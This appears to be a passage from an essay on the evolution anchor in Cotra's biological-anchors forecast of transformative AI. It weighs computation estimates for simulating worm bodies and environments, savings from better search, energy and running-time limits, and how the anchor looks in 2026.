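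Simulating bodies for all of Cotra's worms in Sibernetic would take 150,000 times as much computation as Erdil's total. By Erdil's reckoning, the Earth could never have powered that simulation, even though it easily kept the real worms alive.

10^45 is a more cautious estimate of the quantity Cotra was trying to measure, with some allowance for computation outside neurons. It isn't an estimate of the computation needed to rerun evolution, and it doesn't show whether a simpler simulated world would be enough.

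### Savings from a better search

Engineers could avoid evolution's inefficiencies, which could greatly reduce the computation needed. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. It also tests each mutation separately, even though many have similar effects. A population can get stuck on a design that no small change improves, but a programmer would notice and make a larger change. Much of natural selection may have gone into evolving the molecules that supply cells with energy, which a simulation could skip because computers run on electricity.

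They write that they could find no good basis for estimating how much computation all this would save, and that "for aught we know" it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. They also thought the argument from evolutionary algorithms might need savings of up to 30 orders of magnitude.

The table sets their three figures against several versions of the bill.

| What the simulation includes | No savings | 5 orders saved | 10 orders saved | 25 orders saved |
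|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brains only | 10^41 | 10^36 | 10^31 | 10^16 |
| Flat worm bodies | 10^43 | 10^38 | 10^33 | 10^18 |
| A graphics card per worm | 10^48 | 10^43 | 10^38 | 10^23 |
| Sibernetic bodies | 10^50 | 10^45 | 10^40 | 10^25 |

If better search reduced the computation needed by ten orders of magnitude, it would more than offset the computation for Sibernetic bodies, but a reduction of five orders of magnitude wouldn't offset the computation for the graphics cards. Anyone who says that better search will offset the computation for the environment therefore needs to say how much better the search will be, and nobody has measured that.

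The last column's figure for brains alone is hard to believe. One H100 chip can perform 10^16 FLOP in about ten seconds, and if that were enough, somebody would probably have found human-level AI already. Shulman and Bostrom's estimates for brains were much higher than Cotra's, up to about 3×10^51 FLOP with their most detailed neuron model. Reducing that by 25 orders of magnitude leaves 3×10^26 FLOP, which is at least an amount of computation that companies have had a chance to try.

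The table also assumes that every saving reduces the computing for bodies as well as brains, which isn't true of a more compact brain.

One person replied to Sempere that these savings answer his concern because, although simulating the environment makes a rerun of evolution harder, other things Cotra left out make it much easier. That may well be true, but Ahuja and Schmidt's objection to a minimal world also applies here, because the bound would then depend on a forecast about engineering instead of on history. Another commenter doubted that AI would need evolution's complications, but thought that a generous bound based on evolution should still include them.

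This is less of a problem for a soft bound, since forecasts rely on judgement anyway. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Marius Hobbhahn thought evolutionary methods so inefficient that he cut the anchor's weight from Cotra's 10% to 3%. Yudkowsky went further, arguing that people inventing AI will use computation so differently from evolution that evolution's total isn't relevant, however carefully someone estimates it. Karnofsky agreed that a forecaster could reasonably object to using the total as a median, but found it hard to see how it could have no relevance.

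### How a higher bound changes a forecast

Companies seldom publish how much compute their training runs use, so the gap between today's AI and the anchor has to be estimated. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1×10^25 FLOP. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a review of how Cotra's forecast has fared, gives about 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 and a growth rate in training compute of 3.6 times a year. Extrapolating from each model at that rate gives between 6×10^25 and 3×10^26 FLOP for the largest runs of 2025, and between 2×10^26 and 10^27 for those of 2026. The highest of these estimates is 14 orders of magnitude below the anchor's 10^41 FLOP.

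A forecaster who knows only that transformative AI needs more computing than today's largest run and less than some bound could use a simple rule: give every order of magnitude in between the same probability. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply used this rule to show that raising the bound lowers the probability of each order of magnitude, from 5% if there are 20 between today's largest run and the bound to 2.5% if there are 40.

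Starting from 10^27, the bounds discussed so far work out as follows.

| Upper bound (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude above 10^27 | Probability for each |
|---|---|---|
| 10^41 | 14 | 7.1% |
| 10^43 | 16 | 6.3% |
| 10^48 | 21 | 4.8% |
| 10^60 | 33 | 3.0% |

Simulating simple bodies hardly changes the probability that AI will arrive within the next order of magnitude of computation. Allotting a graphics card to every worm reduces that probability by about a third. Even simulating every atom, at an optimistic one operation per second each, reduces it by little more than half. People who use the anchor as a soft bound can therefore tolerate enormous errors in it.

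The commenter defended the rule by arguing that if a task is possible with 10^43 FLOP and impossible with 10^23, then 10^33 is a reasonable first guess for the point where the chance reaches 50%. A critic in the same discussion replied that programmers often find ways to cut a method's compute tenfold, but that a saving of many orders of magnitude usually means a different kind of method. On this view, the compute required for blind evolution is very weak evidence about the compute required for anything else. Neural networks might stop improving well short of human-level intelligence, however large they become, and no fact about evolution rules that out. The commenter thought that savings like 10^40 to 10^30 were routine for algorithms, and that the slow and fast methods often had strong similarities.

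The critic has a point about what the number can do alone, I think few forecasters would deny, yet Cotra never used it alone.

If the anchor's centre in her model moves from 10^41 to 10^48 FLOP and her spread stays the same, the probability under that anchor that 10^41 FLOP is enough falls from 50% to about 8%. Because the anchor has only 10% of the weight, the probability in the overall forecast falls by roughly four percentage points, and by less for smaller amounts of computing.

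The change is much bigger for someone who relies on the evolution anchor. Karnofsky noted that in Cotra's model the anchor implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. Sempere thought this made it forceful, because it could influence even people who were otherwise very sceptical. For them, the delay from adding seven orders of magnitude depends on how fast computing grows.

| Growth rate | Years for 7 orders of magnitude | Years from 10^27 to 10^41 |
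|---|---|---|
| One order of magnitude every 6.7 years (Shulman and Bostrom, hardware) | 47 | 94 |
| 3.6 times a year (training runs) | 13 | 25 |
| 10.7 times a year (training runs and better algorithms) | 7 | 14 |

The two faster rates can't simply continue. Training runs have grown because companies have spent more each year, and the gains from better algorithms may not carry over to simulating bodies. Energy is another obstacle. At the brain's efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take 2×10^27 joules, or about 500 years of the Earth's entire energy budget. A machine operating at Landauer's limit, with 1,000 erasures per FLOP, would use about a month of that budget. For 10^48 FLOP, the same ideal machine would use about 750,000 years of it.

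### When there are enough operations but not enough time

Running time limits a simulation of evolution, much as it limits a weather model, because each generation must be simulated before the next, no matter how many chips are used.

Suppose a simulation updates each animal only 100 times per simulated second:

10^16 seconds × 100 steps per second = 10^18 steps in a row

If each step took a microsecond, which would be very fast for a computer spread over many buildings, the run would last about 32,000 years. To finish in ten years, the computer would have to complete each step in about a third of a nanosecond, roughly one tick of a modern processor's clock. Light travels only ten centimetres in that time, so distant parts of the machine couldn't exchange information between steps.

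A programmer could shorten each life, or try more variants in each generation in the hope of needing fewer generations. But extra variants are a poor substitute for more generations. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a remark by John Schulman, an AI researcher, that running many independent computations and picking one is far less useful than running a single computation for that many times longer.

Sempere raised running time with the commenter who had proposed the graphics cards. The commenter replied that it didn't matter, because the rerun was only a thought experiment. If the computation would probably work, the commenter argued, most of the probability should fall on smaller amounts of computing. Sempere answered that the amount of computing then can't be used to predict dates on this anchor, since having enough operations doesn't mean anyone can use them for this purpose. The commenter accepted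 that anyone who expected AI to come from a rerun would have to forecast a later date, but thought hardly anyone's forecast depended on that expectation.

### How the anchor looks in 2026

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* praises most of Cotra's reasoning but judges her forecast, which centred on the 2050s, no longer plausible. It attributes the error mainly to underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of her model in 2023, expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year. According to figures that John Crox compiled in 2025, the real gain was about 200%. The combined improvement in computing and algorithms was a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, it predicted human-level AI in 2030.

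Over ten years, the difference between those two rates is nearly five orders of magnitude. That is comparable to many of the proposed corrections for the environment, but it affects every anchor in the model, while the computing needed to simulate an environment mostly affects the evolution anchor.

The evolution anchor plays little part in the review's explanation. Alexander finds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours or days, hardly changes the result. He also gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is 10,000 times Cotra's figure and happens to match Erdil's, but his argument doesn't depend on the difference.

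Ahuja and Schmidt wrote in 2023 that the report mattered less than it had two years earlier, because forecasters could now extrapolate from the progress of actual AI systems. They found such huge numbers hard to take seriously when AI had achieved so much with so little computing. That progress is a good reason to expect transformative AI to need far less than 10^41 FLOP, but it can't show whether 10^41 would be enough to rerun evolution, because nobody has been training AI that way.
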